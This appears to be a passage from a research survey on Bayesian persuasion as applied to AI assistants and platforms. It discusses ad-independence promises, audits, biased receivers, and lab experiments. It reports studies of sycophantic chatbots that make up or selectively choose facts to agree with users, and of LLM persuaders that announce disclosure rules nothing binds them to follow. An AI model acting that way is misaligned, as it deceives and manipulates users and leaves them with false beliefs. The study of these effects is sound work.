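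The second remedy is to show customers less. A rating site displays only "good" or "bad". After a set number of reviews it runs a test, and a seller with too many bad reviews gets a "bad" rating for a fixed time, during which customers ignore him. Customers see neither the individual reviews nor the date of the next test. A seller who can get more bad reviews and still pass the test will sometimes recommend a product whatever its quality, but a customer can't tell when, so she relies on his average conduct. His payoff can then come arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff. The abstract of the published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, states more generally that coarse summary statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without lowering the sender's payoff, while a fully public record often can't.

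This is good for the seller, but customers would rather have the full record. If reviews are accurate, the full record makes honesty the seller's best policy, and customers gain an average of 1/3 per period. The coarse rating lets him come close to the scheme in which they gain nothing.

Even a record of totals can change behavior. In 2002, a self-regulatory body for American securities dealers required brokerages to publish the distribution of their recommendations. According to studies that Best and Quigley cite, "Buy" recommendations then fell from 60% of the total to 42%, and prices responded more strongly to them. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) works out when totals are enough to make a sender's commitment credible. They are enough for the prosecutor because he doesn't care whom the judge convicts. If he must write "guilty" exactly 60 times in 100, he gains nothing by swapping labels between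 files. A sender who does care which case gets which label can cheat without changing the totals. For instance, a platform that bills by the token might earn more from a request that fails slowly than from one that succeeds quickly, and could say "go ahead" just as often but to the wrong requests.

A sender can also persuade without a binding rule or a reputation if it can withhold evidence but not forge it. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender chooses which experiment's outcome to disclose, and the receiver takes that choice into account. Her posteriors can still match those under commitment, provided that silence leads her to take the action the sender likes least. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) likewise finds an equilibrium in which the prosecutor keeps all 60 convictions. An AI system could meet the no-forgery condition with test results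 or logs that users can verify, but not with its own statements about them.

Users of an AI assistant have little of this. Their conversations are private, so one user can't see what the assistant told another, and many never find out whether an answer was right.

### A rule that keeps changing

A learning sender keeps changing its scheme, so records of its past behavior may describe schemes it no longer uses. The online models avoid this problem by assuming that each receiver knows the current scheme. The sender must therefore make a new commitment in every round, and the receiver must learn of it.

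Hidden tests show how much depends on this assumption. Take the even mix of lenient and strict judges again. The prosecutor uses the cautious scheme, which labels 10 innocent defendants "guilty", in 90% of rounds and tests the bold scheme, which labels 30, in the rest. If the judges know which rounds are tests, he averages 39 convictions per 100 cases. Now suppose they know that he runs tests but not when. Then 12 innocent defendants on average share the label with the 30 guilty ones, and "guilty" always means a 71% chance of guilt. The strict judges, who need 75%, now acquit in every round, and his average falls to 21. He could win them back by labeling fewer innocent defendants in ordinary rounds. But "guilty" would then mean 75% in every round, all the judges would convict, and he would learn nothing about which of them are lenient. (These figures are the author's calculation.)

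Companies that run experiments on live users seldom tell them which version of a product they have. When Li and Lin's platform tests a message, the user's choice reveals his prior only because he knows how often the platform sends that message in each state. If he doesn't know this, for example because he is unaware of the tests, his choice shows only how he reacts to the wording, which is also what a reward model learns from logged ratings.

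Users who try to work out the rule for themselves need time. Based on a rough estimate of sampling noise, they need to check about 400 outcomes to distinguish recommendations that are right 50% of the time from ones that are right 45% of the time. If the developer updates the model before then, the outcomes they have checked reflect a rule no longer in use. How this affects users who keep trusting the old rule is a question about imperfect receivers.

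### What could bind an AI system

Developers publish specifications that describe how their models should behave, but a specification doesn't stop anyone from breaking its rules. It also tends to leave out how often the model's confident answers are wrong, which is the information a Bayesian user most needs. She has to know that error rate to interpret a confident answer, and she can't work it out from a statement that the model should admit uncertainty.

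If a developer kept a model version fixed, retraining couldn't change the signaling scheme, and evidence about the model's past answers would remain relevant. The developer would also have to keep the model's instructions unchanged, since rewriting them changes the scheme too. But a fixed version can't learn from its users, so a company that profits from that learning has a reason to replace it.

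An outside auditor could measure the missing frequencies. Checking about 400 answers would be enough to estimate an error rate to within roughly 5 percentage points. The auditor would need to know the right answers, test the version that users get, and repeat the work after each update. Overall rates would not be enough if the company gains from choosing which users get the bad advice.

Advertising has produced the most explicit promise of this kind. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published in February and last updated on August 11, states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It adds that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, that answers will always remain independent and unbiased, and that the company labels ads as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from answers. OpenAI chooses ads by matching them to the conversation, past chats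 and earlier interactions with ads, and gives advertisers only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a narrower promise, reported in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". That wording would allow the company to favor answers that keep people chatting, and so seeing ads, as long as no advertiser paid for it.

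OpenAI names nobody outside the company who checks the promise. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but according to the theory, trust could stay unchanged despite a good deal of interference. Suppose an adviser is honest except when someone tampers with a recommendation. A user with the judge's prior and cutoff who knew about the tampering would still rationally follow the adviser's recommendations until it affected more than three cases in seven. Users who don't know about it have even less reason to react.

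Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its advertising plans, expects the first ads to follow the company's principles but doubts that later ones will. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports her view that the business OpenAI is building "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented Archive of Human Candor Is Dangerous* reports a similar worry about the promise to keep conversations private from advertisers, which she thinks nothing compels the company to honor. This is the prosecutor's problem over a longer period, because the company may be sincere when it announces a rule and only later be tempted to break it. Her suggested remedies include independent bodies with real power over how companies use data.

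An auditor could test part of OpenAI's promise now. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, so the auditor could ask the same shopping questions from free and paid accounts and compare the products recommended. The comparison would miss any influence introduced during training, because it could affect every account equally.

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic made a promise that is easier to check. It ran commercials during the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Any user can see whether Claude shows labeled ads, whereas nobody can tell from a single answer whether advertising influenced it. However, the slogan doesn't prevent Anthropic from changing its mind either.

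### Letting the model announce its own rule

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without prior commitment by having a language model state its disclosure rule in the conversation. For example, a model selling a car might say that it has an 80% chance of lying and a 20% chance of being honest if the car is bad. The receiver, usually another language model, can then apply Bayes' rule to the recommendation that follows.

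In one scenario, Alice wants her neighbor Bob to try vertical farming, which has an 80% chance of working. Bob gains 1 if it works and loses 5 if it doesn't, so without more information he should refuse. Alice's rule is to recommend it whenever it will work and 30% of the time when it won't. If she recommends it, Bob can be 93% sure it will work, and accepting is worth 0.58 to him on average.

The method has two versions, one that shows the receiver the calculations and one that explains the same reasoning in everyday language. The researchers compared both with a simple appeal and a more elaborate rhetorical one in 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of successful attempts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model since superseded, as the persuader, averaged over five receiver models.

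| | Stated rule, with calculations | Stated rule, everyday language | Simple appeal | Rhetorical appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader gets the prior and payoffs | 98% | 83% | 58% | 56% |
| Persuader has to infer them | 87% | 96% | 84% | 86% |

The advantage held up in a larger test of 1,000 further scenarios. The prior and payoffs were supplied, and the receivers' instructions explained Bayesian persuasion. The version with calculations succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 38% for the two ordinary appeals.

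These rates show that receivers believed the stated rule, but they don't show that the persuader followed it. The printed instructions for the version with calculations supply the prior, the payoffs and the rule, and set acceptance as the persuader's goal, but they include no actual state for it to report. If Alice kept to her rule, she would recommend vertical farming in only 86% of cases. Even the most permissive rule that Bob could rationally accept would let her recommend it in only 96% of cases (the author's calculation).

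An unenforced rule is cheap talk, because a persuader who meant to recommend farming every time would announce the same rule. He and his colleagues concede that verifying the rule would require a further commitment, and so on without end. They rely instead on rhetoric, since admitting to probable dishonesty may sound more believable than claiming perfect honesty.

Tests by He and colleagues suggest that the stated rule added little to the texts' persuasiveness. When they removed it, success fell only from 98% to 95% in the version with calculations and from 83% to 78% in the everyday version. In another test, correct calculations persuaded receivers familiar with the theory 80% of the time and wrong ones 56%, but calculations irrelevant to the decision did nearly as well as correct ones, at 75%. They conclude that the air of authority probably contributes more than the correct reasoning.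 When 25 people, mostly graduate students in AI, compared the texts, they found the Bayesian versions more persuasive than the ordinary appeals in 61% of comparisons, but they were rating arguments addressed to someone else and had no decision of their own to make.

In a pilot with 30 scenarios, the persuader's success rate fell from 97% to 33% when the receiver model reasoned skeptically about the persuader's strategy. It rose to 57% when the persuader addressed those doubts directly. In these scenarios, a receiver with no further information loses on average by accepting, so a fully rational receiver who saw that nothing enforced the rule would have refused every time.

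## Theory of imperfect receivers: biased updating and misplaced trust

Persuasion can't make a rational receiver worse off on average, because she updates correctly, picks the best action given her belief, and knows how the sender chooses its messages. Real people can fail at any of these. A judge may read too much into a lab report, or reach the right belief and still give the wrong verdict. She may also reason correctly about the report without knowing that the prosecutor ordered five reports and discarded the other four.

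### Biases that leave the method of solution intact

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020), the receiver makes mistakes when she updates her beliefs, and the sender knows what they are. The paper singles out biases that "systematically distort" beliefs, meaning that the receiver's final belief depends only on the prior and the correct posterior, which is the one Bayes' rule would give. The sender can then calculate the correct posterior, apply the distortion and predict what she will do. The stretched-string method still works if the sender plots its payoff against the correct posterior, taking her distorted reaction into account, and stretches the string over that graph.

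A bias passes this test if her belief after a message depends only on how likely the message was in each state relative to the others. The wording mustn't matter, and neither must the other messages she could have received. Many of the biases that psychologists have described pass:

- moving only a fraction α of the way to the correct posterior, as Pan and colleagues' receiver does
- base-rate neglect, which is giving the prior too little weight
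- reading too much or too little into the evidence
- staying close to a belief that it would be painful to give up
- starting from a different prior, as Li and Lin's overoptimistic customer does

Suppose the judge in the courtroom example neglects base rates. The odds of guilt are 3 to 7, or 0.43, but she uses the square root, 0.65. By the author's calculation, the prosecutor can label about 46 of the 70 innocent defendants "guilty" instead of 30. He gets 76 convictions per 100 cases, and the judge is right in only 54. If she had ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70.

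Correlation neglect, treating related pieces of evidence as independent, fails the test because the receiver's belief depends on how the sender presents the evidence. The correct posterior therefore no longer determines what she does. The next table (the author's calculation) shows what happens if the prosecutor presents several copies of the same report and the judge counts each as a separate finding.

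| Copies of the report | Innocent defendants labeled "guilty" (of 70) | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 46 | 76 | 54 |
| 5 | 59 | 89 | 41 |
| 10 | 64 | 94 | 36 |

With enough copies, the prosecutor can convict nearly everyone. De Clippel and Zhang cite a general result that a sender facing such a receiver can get close to its best possible payoff. An AI system can easily restate one source in ten ways, so this bias may matter more for chatbots than for prosecutors.

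*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that the string method also fails when the sender can persuade a biased receiver in several steps. In its model, no single message makes the receiver certain, but her belief approaches the correct posterior if the sender keeps presenting information that supports it. For example, a receiver might have a prior of 0.25, act once her belief reaches 0.60, and move 40% of the way to the correct posterior after each message. Proof that the state is good raises her belief only to 0.55. If she sees the proof again, her belief reaches 0.73 and she acts (this report's calculation).

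### Overreaction

Pan and colleagues' proof that persuasion can't harm the receiver covers only values of α up to 1. With α above 1, the same formula describes a receiver who overreacts, moving her belief past the correct posterior. In their numerical example, the prior is 0.25, the cutoff is 0.60, and acting is worth the true probability of the good state minus the cutoff. If α were 1.4, bad news would push her belief below zero, so the calculation sets such beliefs to zero. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

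| α | Correct posterior at which she acts | Sender's success rate | Receiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (underreacts) | 75% | 33% | 0.05 |
| 1.00 (correct) | 60% | 42% | 0 |
| 1.40 (overreacts) | 50% | 50% | −0.05 |
| 2.00 (overreacts more) | 43% | 59% | −0.10 |

With α at 1.4, the sender needs a posterior of only 0.50, because the receiver overreacts and believes 0.60. The sender gets her to act half the time. Each time she acts, she expects to break even but loses 0.10 on average, so her overall expected payoff is −0.05, which is worse than if she had received no information. A sender that first assumed she was a perfect Bayesian and then learned her true α would switch from a harmless scheme to a harmful one.

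Her bias hurts her because she overreacts to evidence that the sender has deliberately made weak. Under full disclosure, she would act only when the state was good and earn 0.10, the same as a perfect Bayesian.

A bias in the other direction can protect the receiver. De Clippel and Zhang study a seller who designs a product trial for a customer whose beliefs are always pulled toward a fixed view. If that view is unfavorable to the product, the seller has to recommend it more selectively, and the customer does better than a rational one would. At the ideal strength of bias, she buys exactly when a fully informed customer would. If the unfavorable bias is too strong, no evidence can persuade her. A favorable bias makes her buy too often, and if it is strong enough, the seller can make the sale with an uninformative trial.

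Whether a bias makes a receiver easier or harder to persuade can depend on the problem. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for almost all the biases that pass their test, neither of two different updating rules is better for the sender in every problem. In one of their examples, Abe gathers evidence about a new venture for his manager, who initially thinks success and failure are equally likely. He wants to run the venture if it will succeed, but if she becomes more than 80% sure that it will, she gives it to Bob. If she moves only nine tenths of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, Abe can provide better evidence without losing the job, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

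A sender that doesn't know exactly how the receiver errs may leave a safety margin. If the prosecutor fears that the judge's belief could be off by up to 5 percentage points, he aims for a posterior of 55% instead of 50%. The author calculates that his convictions then fall from 60 to about 55 and her correct verdicts rise from 70 to about 75. The judge benefits from the prosecutor's uncertainty, as in some of the earlier models of exploration.

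### Noisy choice

A person can have the right belief and still choose the wrong action. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, use a standard model of such mistakes called quantal response. The receiver has two actions, and the probability that she takes the one the sender wants is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much better that action is for her than the alternative, given her belief. If β is zero, she picks at random. As β grows, she makes fewer mistakes, and costly mistakes become rarer than cheap ones.

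In the courtroom, Δ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability the judge assigns to guilt. The table compares three judges, using the author's calculations. The "textbook scheme" labels 30 innocent defendants "guilty".

| | Perfect judge | β = 10 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often she convicts when 60% sure of guilt | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| Innocent defendants labeled "guilty" in the prosecutor's best scheme | 30 | 18 | 11 |
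| Convictions per 100, best scheme | 60 | 44 | 36 |
| Convictions per 100, textbook scheme | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| Correct verdicts per 100, best scheme | 70 | 81 | 76 |
| Correct verdicts per 100, no message | 70 | 69 | 58 |

The textbook scheme leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so a noisy judge convicts only half of the people labeled "guilty", and the prosecutor does better with stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues prove that whenever the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the best scheme reveals more information to a less rational receiver. In this example, both noisy judges reach correct verdicts more often than the perfect one, because the prosecutor has to inform them better.

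With more than two states, the sender's payoff also depends on how it reports the bad ones. A "censorship" scheme puts the best states under one favorable message and reveals each of the others truthfully. A "direct" scheme has only two messages, in effect "do it" and "don't". A rational receiver refuses in the bad states under either scheme, so the sender does equally well with both. A noisy receiver sometimes buys a product she knows is only slightly disappointing, but almost never buys one that might be terrible. Censorship keeps those sales and is optimal at every level of noise. The best direct scheme can do worse by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states.

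A sender that doesn't know how noisy the receiver is can use the textbook censorship scheme, the one that would be best against a perfectly rational receiver, and always get at least half of what it could have got by knowing β. In the table, this scheme gets about two thirds of the best result against the judge with β = 10.

This changes if the sender's payoff depends on the state, as it does for a video platform that earns more from some videos than from others. Feng and colleagues show that no scheme can then guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff at every noise level, even with two states. Such a platform has much more to gain from studying how reliably its users choose.

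Noise can also break the guarantee that messages don't hurt. Suppose the judge has β = 10, and a message moves her belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to either 20% or 40%, with equal probability. She should acquit in both cases, so the message is useless to her. But at 40% she is closer to indifference and convicts more often by mistake. Her correct verdicts fall from 69.3 to 68.7 per 100 (the author's calculation). This small drop counts as a loss only if the noise represents mistakes. Feng and colleagues note that noise can also represent differences between people that the sender can't see. In that case, each person makes the right choice by her own standards, and the guarantee holds.

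### A rational user who misjudges the chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) consider a user who updates her beliefs perfectly but is wrong about how the chatbot chooses what to tell her. The chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with whatever she says. It has no particular belief to steer her toward, unlike the prosecutor, and no access to the truth.

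The user wants to know whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulations it is true, and she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with 70% probability and otherwise says the opposite.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
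3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Each message multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once she has received 12 more messages for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, that happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. With a sycophantic one, her own opinions start to come back to her as evidence. If the sycophancy rate is 50%, a user who is more than 60% sure of the falsehood will, on average, get messages that make her surer still. If she leans toward the truth, the same feedback helps her. (The figures in this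 paragraph are the author's calculation.)

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, and measured the share in which the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This share rose with the sycophancy rate and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at 10%. At 100% it reached one half, because nothing the chatbot said depended on the truth and the user ended up convinced of whichever opinion she voiced first. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

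To separate sycophancy from plain inaccuracy, they also simulated a chatbot that sometimes made random claims without regard to the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. This suggests that falsehoods alone do some harm, and that feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's claims adds to it.

A chatbot that may state only truths can still choose which of its two facts to report. Restricting it to truths reduced the number of deluded users but didn't eliminate them, and sycophancy still had a significant effect at a rate of 10%. The feedback is weaker because the chatbot sometimes finds no fact that supports the user. By the author's calculation, at a sycophancy rate of 50%, the user must be about 92% sure of the falsehood before the average message pushes her further toward it, compared with 60% without the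 restriction.

A user who knows about sycophancy has to work out both the truth and how sycophantic her chatbot is. Chandra and colleagues had her start by treating all sycophancy rates as equally likely. She was much less likely to become deluded than a user who didn't know about sycophancy, but at rates from 10% to 50% her risk was still significantly above the baseline. The risk declined from 60% upward, because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easy to recognize as sycophantic. She then discounted what it said and her belief stayed near 50%, so she avoided the delusion but learned little.

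When both changes applied, the risk was again lower than for an unsuspecting user, but it rose with the sycophancy rate and was significantly above the baseline at rates of 20% and higher. An informed user was at more risk from the truthful chatbot than from the one that made things up, probably because, according to the paper, selective truths are harder to recognize as flattery.

The title's phrase "ideal Bayesians" covers both an informed user, who has a correct model of the chatbot, and an unsuspecting user, who does not. Probability theory limits the informed user's risk of delusion. Someone who starts at 50% and interprets messages correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible (the author's calculation). Chandra and colleagues compare her to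 a judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy and still convicts innocent people. The comparison works, and they are right that a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. But the unsuspecting user has no such limit, and up to half of such users end up deluded. Perfect updating doesn't protect them because their trust in the chatbot is misplaced.

The simulated user has no other source of information, which probably makes the results too pessimistic for questions that people can easily look up. The paper's settings were also chosen for plausibility rather than fitted to data, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates. Chat logs of delusional users, discussed in a later section, are a better guide to how often this happens.

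### Platforms that know what looks better than it is

A user can also misjudge what a platform knows. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products. Each product is good or bad. A good one never gives her trouble, while a bad one eventually does, and she then knows it is bad. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning they hide their faults for a while. One of the paper's examples is a mobile game that lets players win early.

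The user knows that glossy products exist and allows for them correctly. As long as nothing goes wrong, she becomes more confident in a product and the platform raises the price to match. Without data on similar users, the platform knows no more than she does, so it offers the product she thinks is best until its faults appear, then moves on to the next. With that data, it can tell from the start which products are glossy. She doesn't realize this, so she learns nothing from which product it offers.

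Suppose that there are two products, each with a 50% chance of being good, and that half of all bad products are glossy. The platform finds that one of the two is glossy and the other isn't. The user will pay 0.50 for either, where a good product is worth 1 and a bad one nothing. The one that isn't glossy has a 67% chance of being good, and the glossy one is certainly bad. (These figures are the author's calculation.)

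What the platform does depends on how long the gloss lasts:

- **If it wears off quickly,** the glossy product will soon disappoint her and stop earning money. The platform offers the other one, and she pays 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average. The data help both of them.
- **If it lasts a long time,** the glossy product is the safer choice for the platform, because the other one might turn out to be bad and show it. She pays 0.50 for something worthless, and the price rises toward 0.67 as her confidence grows.

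Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users and society as a whole gain from the data if gloss is short-lived enough and lose if it is long-lived enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases. When gloss is long-lived enough to hurt users, offering more products can hurt them further. With the numbers above, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. The proof that additional products hurt users assumes that users have similar initial opinions of all the products and that the platform already has enough products.

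For an AI assistant, the equivalent of gloss might be an answer that looks right but fails months later, such as code with a hidden security flaw. Under this model, data on users' reactions are more dangerous for tasks where mistakes take months to appear than for tasks where they appear the same day.

The harm depends on the user not thinking about why she is getting a particular offer. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if she did, there would be an equilibrium in which she treats any offer other than her own favorite as a sign of manipulation. The platform then could not use its extra information. That would protect her from long-lasting gloss, but it would also stop the platform from steering her away from products that would soon disappoint her.

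They suggest limiting what data companies may collect, telling users how companies use their data, and encouraging competition. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary published by the Brookings Institution, says it is unclear whether information about manipulation would change users' behavior much, or whether competing platforms would manipulate less.

### Which guarantees survive

Of these failures, only underreaction preserves the full guarantee that messages can't make the receiver worse off than silence. The guarantee does not hold under overreaction, base-rate neglect or correlation neglect, and it may not hold under noisy choice if the noise consists of mistakes. It also does not hold when the receiver has a wrong model of the sender, even if she updates and chooses perfectly. In every case, Bayes plausibility still limits the correct posteriors but no longer her actual beliefs.

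Guarantees that the sender must meet are more robust to receivers' errors. Zu and colleagues require that recommendations be worth following under the true prior. The sender that exploited the overreacting receiver would fail this requirement, because its recommendation was right only 50% of the time and she needed 60%. Users who trust the platform too much are also safe if they follow recommendations that meet the requirement. But noisy users will sometimes act against these recommendations by mistake, and users who underreact may ignore them.

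The truthful chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model can still influence users by choosing which fact to report, so requiring every statement to be true protects users less than it seems to. Requiring the chatbot to report both of its facts every time would remove that influence completely. Even a user who had never heard of sycophancy would then interpret its messages correctly.

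## Laboratory persuasion games with human players

Economists can test the theory by having people play the prosecutor's game for money. The players know the prior, the payoffs and the message rule, so the theory makes an exact prediction. These games can show how people update on a message from a known rule and act on it. They can't show what happens in open conversation with a chatbot (the subject of the randomized trials), because the message is a single word or color. They also can't show how people with strong prior views respond, since players have no views of their own about which ball a computer will draw, or whether a new belief lasts, since nobody measures their beliefs a week later.

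### The courtroom with colored balls

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested senders and receivers together. According to the 2019 working paper, 384 New York University undergraduates took part. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. This is the courtroom example with a prior of one third and a cutoff of one half.

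Each round had three steps:

1. The sender used sliders to set how often he would send "red", "blue" or a neutral message for each color of ball. The receiver saw this rule.
2. The sender learned the ball's color and could secretly change the rule for that color.
3. The message followed the announced rule with a known probability and the revised rule otherwise. The receiver chose a guess for each message she might get.

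The probability in step 3 was 20%, 80% or 100%, which makes the game a direct test of the theory of partial credibility. At 100%, the experimenters left out step 2. They also varied whether senders could lie. In half of the sessions, senders could send any message for any ball. In the other half, the software blocked "red" for a blue ball and "blue" for a red one, so a sender could hide the color but not misstate it. Students kept the same role for 25 rounds. In each round, they were paired at random and then saw the results. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

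If senders can lie, commitment should make their messages more informative. When a sender has only a 20% chance of being held to his commitment, he will usually be free to say "red" whatever the ball's color, so receivers should ignore him. At 80% or 100%, he should arrange for half of the blue balls to be labeled "red", which leaves the receiver exactly 50% sure that a ball with that label is red.

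If senders can't lie, commitment should make their messages less informative. A sender who isn't bound by a rule will reveal every red ball, because doing so earns him $2. The receiver can then infer that a neutral message means blue, so she always knows the color. A fully committed sender can do better by announcing that he will send the neutral message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A ball that gets the neutral message then has a 50% chance of being red, and the receiver guesses red.

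The table shows how informative the senders' rules were, measured by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. A correlation of 1 means she would always know the color, and 0 means the messages would be useless to her.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies possible: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lies possible: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
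| Lies impossible: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lies impossible: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment had the predicted effect whether or not senders could lie, but the effect was smaller than predicted, especially when they couldn't. Many senders also broke their announced rules when they had the chance. At 80% commitment with lies possible, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced rules and 0.02 for the revised ones.

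The largest departure from the theory is in the last column. The theory predicts that a ban on lying makes no difference under full commitment, but the correlation was more than twice as high with the ban. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". A commitment-blind sender plays as if he had made no commitment, so he says "red" about everything if he can lie and reveals nearly everything if he can't. At 80% commitment, about 30% of the strategies fitted this description when senders could lie, and 33% when they could not. Strategies close to the theory's made up 46% and 23%, respectively.

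A dislike of lying wouldn't explain the gap, because it would have made messages more informative when lies were possible. A statistical model that combined the typical strategies with random mistakes reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap. But the typical strategies came from the same data, so some of that agreement is built in.

### Receivers with different cutoffs

Receivers understood that a rule matters more when it binds the sender. At 20% commitment, their guesses hardly depended on the announced rule, but at 100%, they guessed red more often the more strongly the rule indicated that the ball was red.

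Receivers were still far from perfect Bayesians. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022) reports a simpler game, played by another 70 students, with full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the message made red at least 50% likely, and 11% of the time when it made red less likely. A perfect Bayesian would have guessed red 100% of the time in the first case and never in the second. Some receivers occasionally guessed blue even when the message made it almost certain that the ball was red.

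The word itself also influenced receivers' guesses. When red was at least 50% likely, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% if it was "blue". A perfect Bayesian would have looked only at the frequencies, which these receivers could see. If chatbot users react the same way, publishing a model's error rate might not entirely cancel the effect of its confident wording.

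Individual receivers behaved more consistently than the averages suggest. Fréchette and colleagues estimated the cutoff that best explained each receiver's guesses. In the simpler game, a fixed cutoff fit every guess for 46% of receivers, and more than four fifths of guesses for 89%. About a quarter had cutoffs within 5 percentage points of what the same method would have estimated for a perfect Bayesian. Others were skeptical and needed stronger evidence, or gullible and needed less. At 20% commitment with lies possible, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was gullible.

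This is good evidence for the receiver types in the online models, although each cutoff was chosen to fit the guesses it explains. In a mixed population, a sender who offers slightly weaker evidence loses only the receivers whose cutoffs that evidence no longer meets, whereas in the courtroom example the sender loses everyone. A learning sender can therefore test bolder messages at less risk.

Senders adjusted to more demanding receivers, but by less than the theory predicts. In another version, with 72 students, a correct guess of red paid the receiver only 67 cents, which raised the cutoff to 75%. In theory, the average posterior should have been 63 percentage points higher for red balls than for blue ones, up from 25 in the original game. The observed difference rose from 30 to 42 points. Some senders used a rule that would have suited the original receivers but was too weak to persuade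 a Bayesian with the higher cutoff.

### Separating updating from choice

A receiver who guesses wrong may have misread the evidence or acted badly on a correct belief. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, separated these two errors in an online experiment with 400 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers played the sender.

Each worker answered 20 questions about two urns, X and Y. The computer picked an urn, drew a ball from it and showed the ball's color, and the worker guessed the urn. Workers knew the mix of balls in each urn and the chance that the computer would pick X, which was 20% for half of the workers and 40% for the rest. They received 50 cents plus 3 cents for each correct guess.

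The researchers chose the mixes so that a red ball led to the same set of posteriors in both groups, from 20% to 90%. For example, suppose all the balls in X are red. A red ball then makes X 50% likely if the prior is 20% and a quarter of the balls in Y are red, or if the prior is 40% and two thirds are. Bayesian workers would respond identically in these two cases, since only the posterior matters to them. Workers who always made the best choice would also switch abruptly from Y to X when the posterior reached 50%.

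Neither prediction held. The two groups behaved differently at the same posterior, so at least some workers weren't updating correctly. The share choosing X also rose gradually with the posterior, in an S-shaped curve.

Tang and Ho fitted a model that combines two of the failings in the previous section, with workers' beliefs biased toward a reference belief and their choices noisy. The model also allows for some workers who guess at random. On held-out data, its squared error was 0.051 for the 20% prior and 0.042 for the 40% prior, compared with 0.123 in both cases for a model of perfect Bayesians plus random guessers.

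The gradual curve could come from workers with different fixed cutoffs rather than from noise in each worker's choices. Fréchette and colleagues found that differences between receivers partly explained the smooth average response in their data. A sender with personal data could learn and exploit a fixed cutoff, but it couldn't predict a random slip. In these games, unlike in real purchases, an unusual cutoff is a mistake, because everyone in the same role has the same payoffs.

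### The best scheme against real receivers

Both experiments confirm the theory's central claim that a sender does best by revealing only part of the truth. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that, in their game with full commitment, a sender facing typical receivers would earn least by revealing nothing, more by revealing everything, and most by revealing part of the truth.

But the sender's best mix is more informative than the textbook one. With lies possible, the best rule against these receivers had a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50, which by the author's calculation makes receivers about 57% sure of red rather than 50%. With lies impossible, the correlation was 0.75, which makes them about 71% sure. In Tang and Ho's group with a 40% prior, the best of the tested rules made workers 60% to 70% sure. A worker who followed the textbook rule's signals would have been right 60% of the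 time, the same as with no signal. Under the rules that worked best for the sender, she would have been right 73% to 83% of the time (also the author's calculation).

None of these experiments had an algorithm as the sender. The closest thing to a learning sender was a student with 25 rounds of practice, and many students never learned to use commitment. An algorithm that keeps whatever earns more might learn to use it. When lies were possible, the students' average correlation was only 0.34, so a sender that learned the best rule would have given receivers more information than the students did. It would have given them about the same amount when lies were impossible.

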